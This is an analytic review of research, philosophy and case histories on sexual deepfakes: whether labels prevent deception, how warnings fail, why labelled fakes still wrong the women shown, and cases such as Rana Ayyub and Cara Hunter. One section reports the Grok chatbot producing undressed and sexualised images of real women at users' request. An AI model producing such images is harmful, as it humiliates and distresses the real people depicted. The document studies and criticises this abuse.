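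| Chuck posts it on a forum that everyone knows is for deepfakes | Most likely not | Not on that forum |
| Chuck posts it on that forum, hoping that it will spread to people who will believe it | Yes | Yes, once it spreads |
| Ed shares it in the belief that it is authentic | No | Yes |

Under this theory, honesty depends on what the sender knows and intends, not on what viewers end up believing, so Ed can be honest and still mislead hundreds of people. Flattery and Miller also stress that an honest act can still be wrong, and that posting the video on the deepfake forum may be wrong for reasons other than dishonesty. They lean towards saying that Chuck would not be dishonest if he made the video only for himself, since he would not be misrepresenting anything to anyone.

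A label does not by itself make the sender honest. Flattery and Miller think that someone who adds one to prevent deception, and believes it will work, is probably honest. Someone who adds a watermark only to stay out of trouble, while hoping viewers will miss it, is still being dishonest. So is someone who posts a video for a wide audience and can foresee that others will crop out the mark and pass the video on to that audience. What people call a video needs the same scrutiny. Popova notes that writers have called celebrity look-alike pornography "parody", and suggests that this may be because US law protects parody.

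### Whether make-believe depends on visible flaws

None of these accounts requires visible flaws for something to be treated as fiction. Ordinary films show actors with perfect realism because they are photographed, and audiences still know that the story is invented. Flattery and Miller discuss a popular 2019 video that put actor Steve Buscemi's face on actress Jennifer Lawrence's body. They think viewers recognised it as a joke mainly because the face and body so plainly belonged to different people, and less because of the quality of the fake. A flawless version would have been just as obviously invented, and possibly funnier.

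Make-believe requires viewers to know which parts are invented, but this knowledge doesn't have to be shared. A person who recognises the original footage behind a face swap can treat it as fiction even if the sender insists that it is real. Shared knowledge matters when someone sends the video to others, because the sender can rely on them to treat it as fiction only if they also know which parts are invented.

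A flaw can show that a video is fictional to a viewer who has no other way of knowing. Members of a deepfake forum would still treat its videos as fiction if every flaw disappeared, because they learn what the videos are from the forum. For someone who receives a saved copy from a friend, a flickering jawline may be the only sign that the scene is invented. Such a flaw is harder to crop out than a watermark, but a better generator wouldn't produce it.

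## What knowing it is fake does not prevent

Viewers who know that an image is synthetic won't think the events it shows took place. But the image may still arouse them or lower their opinion of the person it depicts, and it may distress that person even if nobody believes it is real.

### Arousal when people think a picture is AI-made

Marini and colleagues tested whether people find a sexual image less arousing when they think AI made it. All the pictures were photographs of real people in underwear or swimwear, so any difference had to come from what participants believed, not from visible flaws. Each participant rated 60 pictures. The researchers registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to select a convenient result afterwards.

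In the first study, 57 people were told that some of the pictures were genuine and others AI-generated. They rated every picture on two six-point scales, for how much it aroused them and how real they thought it was. The more real they thought a picture was, the more arousing they found it. The effect was modest, with a d of 0.34 (on this common measure of effect size, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium). Men's estimated arousal was 3.3 for pictures one standard deviation above average in perceived realness and 2.7 for pictures one standard deviation below. For women, the figures were 2.6 and 2.0.

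These results don't show which judgement came first, since people might decide that a picture is real because it arouses them. In the second study, Marini and colleagues therefore told a new group of 108 people that 30 pictures were the work of professional photographers and 30 showed AI-generated bodies, and varied which set got which label between participants. People reported less arousal for the supposedly generated pictures (d = 0.43), a difference of about 9% in the statistical model.

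The paper's table of averages contradicts its text on this second result. In the table, the pictures described as AI-generated have the higher scores (3.33 against 3.09 for men, and 2.17 against 1.96 for women). The abstract, results and discussion all report the opposite, so the table's labels are probably swapped. Until someone checks them against the data, the second study is weaker evidence than it appears.

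Men still reported arousal under both descriptions, whichever way round the labels belong. Their average was above 3 for each, on a scale where 1 meant "not arousing at all". Marini and colleagues make the same point, and compare the arousal to feeling sorry for Anna Karenina while knowing she is a character in a novel.

The participants were mostly young, the analysis covered only those who chose to see the opposite sex, and everyone reported their own arousal. In the second study, each person saw both descriptions, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected. The pictures were mild, and nobody yet knows whether the result holds for explicit ones.

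It may not hold for sexual deepfakes either. The researchers told participants that the generated bodies did not belong to real people. One explanation they offer for the effect is that a viewer could, in principle, get to know a real person. But the woman in a sexual deepfake does exist, and viewers often choose the video because of who she is. Knowing that the scene is fake might therefore reduce their arousal less than it did in this study.

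Marini and colleagues discuss a hopeful prediction that forged intimate images will lose some of their appeal, and spread less, once people suspect that any such image may be fake. They add that some perpetrators might then try to verify the images, which would further invade the privacy of the people shown.

### Associations that are not beliefs

The philosopher Tamar Gendler coined the word "alief" for an automatic reaction or association that can conflict with what a person believes. In one of Gendler's examples, people are reluctant to eat fudge shaped like dog faeces even though they know it is fudge. They have no false belief to correct, so telling them again that it is fudge doesn't help much.

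Harris, who argued that viewers can discount a video from a dubious source, thinks this protection is incomplete, because even viewers who don't believe a deepfake may come to associate the person with what it showed. Suppose a man sees a sexual deepfake of a colleague on a site that labels it as fake. He never thinks she made such a film, but the scene comes to mind whenever she speaks in a meeting, and he begins to take her less seriously. The label can't prevent this, because he already believes the video is fake.

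If Harris is right, a more realistic image could affect even viewers who know it is fake, since it may leave a stronger association than a crude one. But realism can't be necessary, because an obscene rumour or a written story can also leave an association that is hard to forget.

Evidence is mixed on whether automatic reactions depend on what people believe. Marini and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reported stronger feelings about video clips presented as documentary than about clips presented as fiction, but their bodies reacted about equally to both. This roughly fits the idea of alief. In later experiments by the same team, however, people had weaker physical reactions to unpleasant pictures they believed were fake, and also reported weaker feelings about them.

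### Whether warnings stop a fake from influencing judgement

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, with 673 participants in total, that tested more directly whether people can disregard a deepfake after a warning, though only with non-sexual videos. In the first two, the video appeared to show an invented local official called John Carter, secretly filmed in a bar, admitting that he had taken a bribe. In the third, an invented vegan influencer confessed to eating meat.

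Some participants first read a warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Participants then rated whether the person was guilty, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". In the second experiment, the average rating was 2.14 without a warning and 0.62 with one. It was −0.29 in a comparison group that watched a version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession. The warning therefore removed more than half of the video's influence, but not all of it.

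Some of the warned participants may not have believed the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore looked separately at those who said afterwards that the video was a deepfake. In the first experiment, 54% of them still concluded that Carter was guilty and gave the video as a reason, compared with 12% of the group that couldn't hear the confession. The shares were 45% in the second experiment and 50% in the third.

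This reasoning is strange, because a fabricated confession is no evidence of a bribe. Participants may have been judging a story. They knew that Carter was invented, and in a story a secretly filmed confession usually means that the character did it. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that this "nested fiction" may have confused people, although no participant's written explanation showed this. Participants also had almost no other information to judge by, whereas people who see a deepfake of someone they know can draw on what else they know about her.

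A larger study, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), found the same pattern in two experiments with 1,250 people each. Participants read about an invented hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake in which a witness named a local politician as the driver. A warning that the video was likely a deepfake lowered viewers' ratings of the politician's guilt, but the ratings stayed clearly higher than those of people who had not seen the video. In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness had fraud convictions. The warning and the news of the convictions together removed only about half of the video's effect, measured against an unwarned group who heard that the witness was a respected doctor.

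Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike gaps in their understanding of an event. Someone had driven away from the accident, and participants who discarded the deepfake were left without a culprit. If this is the main reason, the result may not carry over well to sexual deepfakes, which seldom answer a question the viewer was already asking. The same researchers also note that corrections have often eliminated the effect of false accusations on what people think of the accused.

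An experiment using deepfakes of real politicians is closer to the kind of damage Harris describes. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports on research by Michael Hameleers and colleagues, who recruited more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands in 2021. Some watched a deepfake of the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters, or of Sybrand Buma, a moderate Dutch politician, giving an extreme speech against immigrants. On average, participants found these videos much less believable than genuine ones, but their opinions of both politicians still fell. Fact-checks made people believe the videos even less but did not repair the politicians' reputations.

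The damage was greatest among people who had supported the politician, and most of it had faded by the end of the week. Among the Americans, seeing the video twice increased the damage without making the video more believable. This is relevant to sexual deepfakes, which people can save and rewatch. But the averages don't show that the viewers who disbelieved the video were the same ones who lowered their opinion of the politician.

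Other findings are more reassuring. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) found that homemade political deepfakes could give people false memories of scandals and, in some cases, reduce their stated intention to vote for a politician by up to 20%, but plain text often worked just as well. A follow-up with 300 people found no lasting change in beliefs or memories after the researchers explained the deception. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of 22 papers, found the evidence inconclusive on whether deepfakes are especially persuasive, partly because many experiments had not compared them with anything else.

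A full explanation from the people who made the fake may therefore work when a one-line warning does not, but viewers of sexual deepfakes are unlikely to get such an explanation. Labels will probably stop most of them from believing that the event happened, though some will probably still think a little less of the person shown. It is not known how much labelled sexual images lower viewers' opinion of that person, or how long the effect lasts.

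### The Grok images and the people they showed

In early 2026, X users had the platform's chatbot, Grok, undress women in photographs or place them in sexual scenes. *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power* (Mahr, 2026) reports that hundreds of these pictures spread across X within days. Some showed women covered in blood and bruises. Officials in France and India announced investigations. Malaysia and Indonesia banned the chatbot, and X then stopped it from producing sexualised images of real people in places where such images are illegal.

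Many people knew that these pictures were AI-made, and some used this as a defence. *How AI-generated sexual images cause real harm* (Fisher, 2026) quotes users who called the pictures "fictional" or "no more real than a Tom & Jerry cartoon". But women whose photographs had been altered were distressed even though they knew the scenes were false. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, told the BBC that she knew the pictures of her were AI, but "viscerally inside it's very, very realistic".

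Fisher explains this reaction as a "recalcitrant" emotion, a strong feeling that clashes with what someone believes. A person looking down from a tall building can be terrified while knowing that the barrier is safe. A nudified image can produce a similar clash because it starts from a real photograph and the result looks like the woman's own body. People also identify closely with how they appear online. So a woman can feel as exposed as if someone had shared a genuine intimate picture, even though she knows the image is fake.

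Fisher's explanation has two parts, the realism of the image and the motive behind it. Somebody felt entitled to use a woman's photograph to depict her naked for other people to see. She can know the image is fake and still be distressed by this, because she correctly believes that a stranger wanted to humiliate her in public.

If the distress comes from realism, it should grow as generators improve, and Fisher expects realistic AI video to make it worse. If it comes from the motive, a clumsy picture could hurt nearly as much as a flawless one. Both probably contribute, but nobody seems to have measured how much. Fisher cites research finding that the psychological effects of sharing sexual images without consent are often comparable to those of sexual violence, though that research was not specifically about images that everyone knew to be fake.

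Fisher compares synthetic sexual images to assaults on people's avatars in virtual reality. Nobody touches the user's body, and other people often dismiss the assault as unreal, but users who identify with their avatars report serious distress. A *Tom & Jerry* cartoon is a poor comparison for either case because it doesn't represent a real person.

Disbelief doesn't prevent hostility from viewers either. In 2018, unknown people targeted the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub with a fabricated pornographic video. Mahr writes that few people believed it, but that it still set off a wave of sexual abuse and rape threats. Mahr doesn't say how anyone established that few believed it. Still, people who want to frighten a journalist into silence can use a video against her without thinking it is genuine.

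### How the public judges a labelled fake

In *Deepfake Privacy*, Kugler and Pace (2021) found that labelling pornographic deepfakes as fictional did not make a representative sample of US adults judge them much less wrong. Participants still considered them extremely harmful, and an overwhelming majority wanted criminal penalties for people who made them without consent. They did judge non-sexual deepfakes much less wrong when the videos were labelled as fictional, or when they did not show the person doing something discreditable, such as taking illegal drugs. This suggests that deception is not the main reason people object to sexual deepfakes.

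In a further study, participants thought that making and sharing a pornographic deepfake was as harmful as sharing a genuine intimate recording without consent, and slightly more blameworthy. This is surprising if what matters is whether the image is true, because only the genuine recording exposes something real about the victim. Perhaps participants blamed the deepfake's maker for inventing the scene as well as for sharing it.

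These are opinions about wrongness and harm, which may differ from the harm that victims suffer. Participants may also have objected to labelled videos because they expected the videos to lose their labels soon, in which case they were still partly worried about deception. But they would then have applied this worry unevenly, since non-sexual videos can lose their labels just as easily. Kugler and Pace conclude that US law should treat pornographic deepfakes like genuine recordings shared without consent, and not mainly as defamation.

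### What is wrong if nobody is fooled

People can agree that a labelled sexual deepfake wrongs someone without agreeing on why. Benn rejects the seemingly obvious explanation that it violates the woman's privacy. The original photograph may be an ordinary one that she posted herself, and the private scene in the finished image never took place, so nobody has intruded on it. The image only simulates a violation of her privacy.

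Benn's own explanation is that pornography "of" someone requires her consent. Benn starts with genuine recordings. A couple who agree to have sex in a holiday flat have not agreed to appear on its owner's hidden camera, so consent to an act is separate from consent to an image of it. Benn then argues that an ordinary picture can become pornography when someone changes its content or its setting. The philosopher Michael Rea noticed that the same nude photograph of Marilyn Monroe would be pornography in *Hustler* but was not when it appeared in *Life*. Adding sexual content to a holiday snapshot similarly changes what people will use it for, and the person in it then has to consent.

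The need for consent doesn't depend on realism. Benn points out that a pornographic photograph still requires consent after a filter makes it look hand-drawn. But the connection between a person and an image can be too weak to require consent. If someone took a single pixel from your photograph to colour the skin in a sexual picture, you would probably have no claim. Benn leaves open how strong the connection must be. This matters for pictures of invented people too, since everyone in a generator's training pictures may have contributed something, but usually far too little for anyone to recognise.

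Other philosophers begin with how a person appears to other people. Story and Jenkins, as Kirkpatrick (2026) describes their view in *Deepfakes at face value*, argue that people have a right not to have others tamper with their social identity. A teacher may want her pupils to know her only as a teacher. If someone circulates a sexual deepfake of her, she loses some control over what kind of relationship she has with them, even if every pupil knows it is fake. On this view, the wrong becomes more worrying as the fake becomes harder to doubt.

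In a related account, de Ruiter (2021) argues that the distinctive wrong of deepfakes is that they show people in ways they would be unwilling to be shown. De Ruiter holds that image and voice are so closely tied to identity that protection against such realistic manipulation should be a fundamental moral right.

Kirkpatrick thinks both accounts miss something, and tries to show this with a hypothetical deepfake. Someone re-creates a pornographic actor's published scene frame by frame, using a body double and the actor's face. The actor really did perform that scene and was happy for people to see it, so the copy gives nobody a false impression of what the actor does. Kirkpatrick thinks making the copy still wrongs the actor, and compares it to forging a cheque. If you owe me £50 and I forge your signature on a cheque for £50, I get only what you owed me, but I have still made a decision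 that was yours.

Kirkpatrick concludes that people have an interest in deciding what others may do with their face and voice, regardless of any benefit or harm that follows. Using someone's features to generate a performance she never gave takes that decision away from her. Kirkpatrick thinks ordinary drawings are different because an artist interprets a person's appearance rather than feeding it into a machine that generates new actions. The cheque example is more convincing than the copied scene, because some people will think the actor in the copied scene is really complaining about unpaid work.

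In *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, Rini and Cohen (2022) describe two harms that don't require anyone to believe the video. They call the first "virtual domination". Members of early deepfake forums casually requested particular actresses in particular scenes, and neither the actress nor the performer whose body appeared had any say in the result. Rini and Cohen regard this as an extreme form of treating women as objects, and think even people who don't object to ordinary pornography should see what is wrong with it.

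They call the second "illocutionary harm", which means forcing someone to say something she would rather not say. They illustrate it with a story about the US politician Lyndon Johnson, which they consider almost certainly untrue. Johnson supposedly told an aide to spread an obscene rumour about an opponent. When the aide objected that nobody would believe it, Johnson replied that he only wanted to make the man deny it. A deepfake can have the same effect, because even if everyone accepts the denial, the person has had to publicly discuss an obscene video of themselves.

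Rini and Cohen have public figures in mind, but a private person may find it just as hard to respond to a deepfake. A woman who learns that a labelled deepfake of her is going around at work can say nothing and wonder what her colleagues think, or raise it with people who may not have heard of it. Her colleagues will accept a denial more easily if they already know the deepfake is fake, but she still has to decide whether to make one.

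Mahr focuses more on how people use such images than on the individual image. Mahr argues that the aim is often to expose and humiliate a woman, and that convincing anyone the scene happened is secondary. Mahr calls this "visual coercion" and places it on a continuum with harassment and other sexual abuse. One piece of evidence is that the makers of the 2019 nudifying application trained it only on women's bodies, so it could not do the same to men. Mahr takes this as a sign of who they expected would view the images and who would appear in them.

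This fits the attacks on journalists and politicians better than it fits some other uses of sexual deepfakes. Many members of the communities Popova studied may not have thought about whether the actresses would find out. Mahr could reply that a practice can express power over women without each viewer intending it. But then "coercion" becomes harder to justify, since coercing someone normally involves trying to affect what she does or feels.

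### Private images and the criminal law

These accounts lead to different conclusions about images that only the maker sees. The entries for Rini and Cohen and for Mahr in the table's last column are inferences from their arguments.

| Account | What wrongs the person shown | Does anyone else have to see the image? |
|---|---|---|
| Benn | Using her likeness or photograph for pornography without her consent | No |
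| Kirkpatrick | Using her face or voice to generate acts she did not choose | No |
| Story and Jenkins | Tampering with her social identity | Yes |
| de Ruiter | Showing her in ways she would be unwilling to be shown | Yes, as Kirkpatrick reads it |
| Rini and Cohen | Treating her as a plaything, or forcing her to issue a denial | Probably not for the first, but yes for the second |
| Mahr | Using a sexual image to exert power over her | Usually |

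The philosopher Carl Öhman isolates this problem with a case that Kirkpatrick discusses. A man makes a sexual deepfake from pictures that a woman has posted online. The technology guarantees that nobody but him can ever see it or learn that it exists. Öhman thinks most people would still say the man has done something wrong. Yet many of them see nothing wrong with a private sexual fantasy about her, even though it has the same content, the same audience of one and the same lack of consent. If the deepfake is wrong and the fantasy is not, some difference between them must explain why.

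Öhman argues that sexual deepfakes, including private ones, are part of a larger practice in which men make and watch degrading images of women, so we can't find the difference by looking at one man and one image. Kirkpatrick agrees that this explains much of what is wrong with deepfake pornography in general, but doubts that it explains this case. If the person in the deepfake were a rich, heterosexual white man, most people would probably still think that someone had wronged him, although he isn't systematically oppressed as a man.

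Kirkpatrick argues that a fantasy stays in the mind of the person who has it, while a deepfake uses data from someone's actual face to make a new object. A sceptic can accept this and still ask why the difference matters morally when the deepfake never affects the person depicted. Kirkpatrick admits that people's intuitions about private deepfakes are less firm than their intuitions about other harmless wrongs, and that the argument may reach a stalemate here. Story and Jenkins don't think it obvious that making a deepfake and keeping it strictly private is inherently wrong.

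Öhman's guarantee never holds in real life. Phones get lost, accounts get hacked, and partners look at each other's computers, as when the fiancé mentioned earlier was found out through his search history. A deepfake is a file that someone else could find, so making one exposes the person depicted to a risk that a fantasy does not. That is a good reason to object to real private deepfakes, even if the perfectly secret one remains a puzzle. But this objection depends on possible harm, and a careful maker can reduce the risk.

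People who oppose making private creation a crime have a better case than the users who dismissed the Grok images as cartoons, because they can accept that private creation is wrong and still deny that the state should punish it. Many wrongs are not crimes. One of Kirkpatrick's examples of a harmless wrong is secretly breaking a promise not to photograph someone, and few people would want the police involved in that. If the case against a perfectly private image rests on an intuition that not all thoughtful people share, it is a weak basis for a criminal conviction. Enforcing such a law could also mean searching people's devices, including teenagers', for pictures they have never shown anyone.

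The other side can answer that a court can't know whether a picture would have stayed private, and that punishing someone after they share it can't undo the result. The law also punishes some preparations for harm. For example, a person who forges a cheque in order to cash it may commit an offence before reaching the bank. The strength of this argument depends on how often private images get out, and there is little evidence about that.

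The sceptics' argument is strongest for images that stay on one person's device, and much weaker for sexual deepfakes that people publish and excuse with a label. The Grok pictures appeared on a public platform, where the women pictured and people who knew them could see the images.

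## When synthetic sexual images have been believed

Many people who saw the Grok pictures knew where they came from. Other sexual images have reached people with no indication of their origin except a claim that they were real. Some recipients have believed them, though it is usually hard to say how many. News reports give the number of shares and quote abusive messages, but people also share a video, or use it to insult someone, when they know it is fake. Better evidence comes from people who asked the woman depicted whether it was her, or who treated her as though they already knew it was.

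### Rana Ayyub, 2018

Ayyub, an investigative journalist based in Mumbai, had criticised India's ruling party, the BJP. According to RSF's *Yet another hate campaign against Indian journalist Rana Ayyub*, the campaign against her began with a fake tweet from a television channel, which falsely claimed that she had defended men who raped a child. Afterwards, on 23 April, she received three-minute pornographic videos in which somebody had put her face on other women's bodies, she told the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2018). In an interview with The World (2019), she said that a man had warned her on WhatsApp that what he was about to send was disturbing, and that she watched three or four frames and froze.

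*Defamation in the time of Deepfakes* (George, 2024) draws on an essay Ayyub wrote later that year. People shared the video tens of thousands of times on WhatsApp and Twitter, and strangers wrote to ask what she charged for sex. She went to hospital with anxiety and heart palpitations, and afterwards held back from posting opinions she would once have shared.

Ayyub's is probably the best-known case of a sexual deepfake used against a journalist, but it is weak evidence that such videos deceive people. A man who asked for her rates might have believed the video or might only have wanted to humiliate her. None of these accounts identifies a viewer who believed it was genuine, so Mahr may be right that few people did.

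Ayyub said publicly that the videos were fake and complained to the Delhi police. Her lawyer told HuffPost India that the police clearly did not know how to investigate. In June 2019, Ayyub wrote to the police again because accounts were still sharing the fake tweets. The false quotation, which was made without AI, had by then circulated for more than a year.

### Cara Hunter, 2022

The evidence of belief is much better in the case of Cara Hunter, a Social Democratic and Labour Party member of the Northern Ireland Assembly. In April 2022, less than three weeks before an election, a stranger asked her whether she was the woman in a pornographic video circulating on WhatsApp. The Guardian's *‘It was extremely pornographic’* (2025) reports that her uncle hammered on her door after a friend showed him the video. She had to explain to him, and later to her father, that it wasn't real. People she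 used to speak to crossed the road to avoid her, and a man in the street asked her for sex.

A woman told The Irish Times (*Online abuse*, 2022) that men she had never met had written that people would now see what she was "really like". They seemed to her to enjoy thinking they had caught her out.

It is less clear what these people had seen. Two months after the event, The Irish Times described a 44-second clip cut from a film on an American pornography site, in which the woman's face was obscured. The message also included a photograph of Hunter putting up election posters and a bikini photograph taken from her private social media account. Some later reports describe a face swap. BBC's *Creator of deepfake images of MLA yet to be found* states that somebody digitally put her face on another person's, and The Decoder's *Deepfake porn targets politician showing how AI can be weaponized*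 quotes a talk in which Hunter called the woman "eerily like me". Belfast Telegraph's *SDLP’s Cara Hunter issues call for urgent action on ‘terrifying’ deepfakes* (2025) says only that the clip circulated with false claims that she appeared in it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 903* lists the case as an alleged deepfake.

Hunter found the original film herself by running screenshots through reverse image search. The Guardian reports that it showed "the original woman's face". This is consistent with a face swap, but also with a clip taken from the film without a face swap and cut to leave out the shots showing the woman's face. More than one version may have circulated. The police never traced who was responsible, so we may never know whether a face swap was used.

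If the 2022 description is right, the clip deceived her uncle without any use of AI. The photographs beside it suggested who was in it, and the face was too obscured for viewers to tell otherwise. On either account, the room, the body and the movement came from a real film, so they had no synthetic flaws for viewers to notice.

Hunter's party advised her to say nothing. She remembers being told that if 10,000 people knew about the video, 100,000 would know after a press release. She feared people would take her silence as an admission, but she followed the advice, won her seat by 14 votes and went public afterwards. She told the Belfast Telegraph that by 2025 most people knew it wasn't her, though now and then somebody would still mention it and "think it's a leak".

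Diane Forsythe, a Democratic Unionist candidate in the same election, had a similar experience. A Sunday newspaper rang her party about a pornographic video that people had falsely linked to her. The paper didn't publish, but the video spread widely in the last week of the campaign, with explicit screenshots placed beside her election posters. Instead of staying silent, the party publicly condemned the material and threatened prosecution for anyone who shared it. Forsythe also won, and six weeks later she was still getting messages about the video. Two candidates are too few to show whether silence or denial works better, but neither ended the matter.

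### Cases where the evidence of belief is thinner

In November 2025 an account on X posted a video that appeared to show the Pakistani journalist Benazir Shah dancing in a nightclub. The video was not explicit, but it was evidently meant to damage her reputation in a similar way. According to Pakistan's Daily Times, a frame-by-frame check found flickering skin tones and a distorted outline around the face. An image search then found footage of an Indian actress that was identical except for the face. Public apologies followed, but the video stayed online and kept gaining views.

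The information minister promised action against those responsible, according to OECD's *Pakistani Journalist Benazir Shah Targeted by AI-Generated Deepfake Video* (2025). Shah chose not to go to court because she worried about misuse of the country's cybercrime laws. A correction was available within days and anyone could repeat the search, but the correction did not accompany the video.

View counts don't show how many people believed a clip was real. AAP FactCheck (2025) examined a clip of an Australian senator kissing a former broadcaster. More than 260,000 people saw it in one Facebook post during that year's election campaign, but signs of AI were visible throughout its six seconds, and many viewers may have found it funny.

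Serious consequences do not prove that a deepfake was believed, either. George cites a woman whose employer dismissed her after seeing a deepfake of her. The employer may have thought it was genuine, or may have known it was fake and wanted to avoid embarrassment.

Even the person shown in a synthetic video may briefly wonder whether it is real. The British campaigner Kate Isaacs became a target after she helped get non-consensual videos removed from a large pornography site in 2020. In an interview collected by the AI Incident Database, she recalled seeing a deepfake of herself and asking, "Did I have sex with this person?" Unlike any other viewer, she could check the video against her own memory.

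### Invented people with real followers

When an account belongs to an invented person, followers mistakenly believe that she exists. Because she doesn't, no acquaintance can say that the scene is out of character, and she can't deny it herself.

The Pulitzer Center describes an Instagram account in India that appeared to belong to a woman who had spent six years as a sex worker in Delhi and had paid 2.5 million rupees for her freedom. The posts carried location tags from Indian cities and showed receipts for charitable donations. After a picture of her with an American adult film actress went viral, the account grew from 82,000 followers to 1.4 million in days. An entertainment outlet then ran a 1,200-word profile of her.

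Most of this evidence came from outside the pictures of her. Receipts and location tags suggest an ordinary life, and someone who read the profile could reasonably assume that a journalist had checked that she existed. The follower count would also have reassured newcomers, although it doesn't measure how many followers believed in her. The Pulitzer Center calls hers a revenge account and describes the case as abuse of real women's images, so although her life story was invented, her likeness apparently was not.

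Someone can also make an invented person more believable by copying a real person's words. NPR's *This TikTok video is fake* (2025) describes a non-sexual account in which a realistic young presenter repeated a rumour to the camera. Two forensic experts thought that both the face and the voice were AI-generated. The words sounded natural because they were exactly those another creator had spoken in a video posted days earlier. The match also exposed the copy, which by then had more than 200,000 views.

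People seem to need little evidence before they respond to a stranger as real. *Cognitive biases and emotional triggers make AI-generated images highly deceptive* (Setionago, 2026) reports on a study in which Márk Miskolczi analysed 8,922 comments on 146 AI-generated images from 12 public Facebook pages. None of the themes was sexual. Miskolczi had screened the images for flaws such as distorted anatomy and malformed writing, so a careful viewer could probably have doubted many of them. The most common comments were birthday wishes, at 22% of the total.

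The study can't show how many of these people believed what they saw, and some may have been joking. But wishing a stranger a happy birthday or following an attractive woman on Instagram risks little, so people have little reason to check first whether the person is real. A follower who later sends her money or confides in her has more to lose, but by then may no longer question whether she is real.

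*Disclosures and literacy as determinants of AI influencer recognition* (2026) describes an experiment in which young adults were better at recognising AI-generated influencers if they saw a disclosure or had a short lesson on the subject. Participants who recognised the influencers as AI-generated still compared themselves with them and felt worse as a result.

### What creators and sharers say they want

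Someone who makes or shares a sexual deepfake may or may not need others to believe it, depending on their aim. The best evidence on this is a survey by Rebecca Umbach and colleagues, *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse* (2026), which Hedrih (2026) details in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*. A market research company recruited 7,231 people from its online panels, about 2,400 each in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

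Overall, 3.2% of respondents said they had created, shared or threatened to share AI-made sexual images of someone without permission. The figure was 6.1% in the UK, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the US. The simple average of these is about 4.1%, but the researchers presumably weighted by population, which gives roughly 3.2%. Döring and Le (2026) cite the same overall figure.

People who created the images most often said they wanted to experiment with the technology or show off, while those who shared them most often said they did it for fun or as a joke.

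| Aim | Creators | Sharers |
|---|---|---|
| To destroy the target's reputation | 22% | 26% |
| Financial gain | 12% | 20% |

These percentages come from a few hundred people at most, all reporting on their own conduct, and some may have said "a joke" to make the act sound less serious. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn et al., 2025) examines how perpetrators justify and minimise what they did, drawing on interviews with ten perpetrators and 15 victims in Australia.

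About a quarter of sharers admitted that they wanted to destroy someone's reputation, which gave them a reason to hide that the image was fake. Some may not have hidden it, because a fake can humiliate someone even without a false story. Fakes shared as jokes can also end up being believed, because a man who sends one to friends who know it is fake can't control what they tell the next person. Hunter's uncle saw the video because a friend showed it to him.

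A further 0.3% of respondents had threatened to share altered sexual images that did not exist. Only the target has to believe that the image exists for such a threat to work, and she never sees it. As fakes become easier to make, she has less reason to think the threat is a bluff.

The survey also found that 18% of people had deliberately viewed sexual deepfakes, mostly out of curiosity. Like the Common Sense Media survey of teenagers, it could not count anyone who had believed a deepfake was real.

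### Where belief costs more

*Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (Sultana, Saha and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what happens to a woman after such an image spreads. The researchers interviewed 15 women aged 18 to 45 in Bengali, for 30 to 45 minutes each. The women mainly feared that manipulated pictures of them would circulate quickly and that people would treat the pictures as credible evidence. They were less afraid of the manipulation itself.

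One participant, an NGO worker who had travelled around the country, said most people there didn't know such content could exist. In the earlier Bayesian example, such viewers would start with a very high prior that an image is genuine. Many participants knew little about deepfakes themselves, and even those who had heard of them had few ways to check whether an image was real.

A 23-year-old student, whom the researchers call Riya, was active in several campus organisations. Some of her peers manipulated her face in explicit images and circulated them, and the images reached her friends and relatives. People pressed her to resign from all the organisations, and her mother told her to give up her studies and leave campus. Riya did not go to the police because she thought that they couldn't identify anyone and that a complaint would bring publicity and retaliation.

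The researchers don't say whether Riya's mother believed the images, but it may have made little difference whether she did. Participants said that a woman is likely to be blamed even when people know the content is fake, and a family that fears gossip may act on what the neighbours might think. Showing that an image is fake would then help less than it did for Hunter, because the woman is punished for the scandal as well as for the supposed act.

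Norms also affect whether a woman can correct the belief. One participant asked how she would begin to explain such a thing to her parents, when they could not discuss sex. Hunter was able to tell her father, though she found it heartbreaking. Another participant said police officers look at a woman who reports a fake as though it were her fault, and ask why she put her photographs online.

Sexual deepfakes do less harm to men. One of the women said that if a deepfake showed a boy, people would say he was just a boy and let it go. Döring and Le argue more generally that fabricated sexual images set off existing habits of shaming women for sex, and that these habits have no equivalent for men. This would help explain why women suffer most of the reported harm even though sharers in Umbach's survey more often reported sharing images of men (56%) than of women (41%). "No equivalent" may be too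 strong, since the Bangladeshi participant thought men suffered too, though far less.

Fifteen interviews can't establish how often people in Bangladesh believe sexual deepfakes, and the sample left out women without internet access. The women mostly described what they expected others to think. But their fear doesn't depend on many people believing the images. If 500 people see an image of a woman and ten believe it's real, the harm to her depends heavily on whether those ten are strangers or include the people who decide if she can stay at university.

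### What the believed images have in common

People can also deceive others with unaltered images. The Indian fact-checking site Alt News investigated pictures of a partly undressed woman that social media users said showed an activist. One message said that a video of her had been found. A reverse image search found the same photographs on pornography sites, where they had appeared with no connection to the activist. The table lists this case with the others.

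| Person shown | Where the pictures came from | What linked them to her | Was AI needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayyub | Pornographic video | Her face on another woman's body | Yes, or similar editing |
| Hunter | Film on a pornography site | Her photographs and a claim, perhaps also her face | Uncertain |
| Forsythe | Online pornographic video | A claim, and her election posters | No sign of it |
| Shah | Video of an Indian actress | Her face | Yes, or similar editing |
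| Indian activist | Photographs on pornography sites | A claim | No |

In every case, someone took real footage or photographs from a place where viewers would have understood them. The film that Hunter traced was ordinary commercial pornography with a different woman in it on the original site, but became a rumour about a candidate when it circulated on WhatsApp.

A story about how the recording was discovered also recurs, though less consistently. The activist's video was supposedly found, and people still think Hunter's was leaked. Such a story explains why nobody has seen the recording before and why it looks nothing like the person's public life, both of which would otherwise be reasons for doubt.

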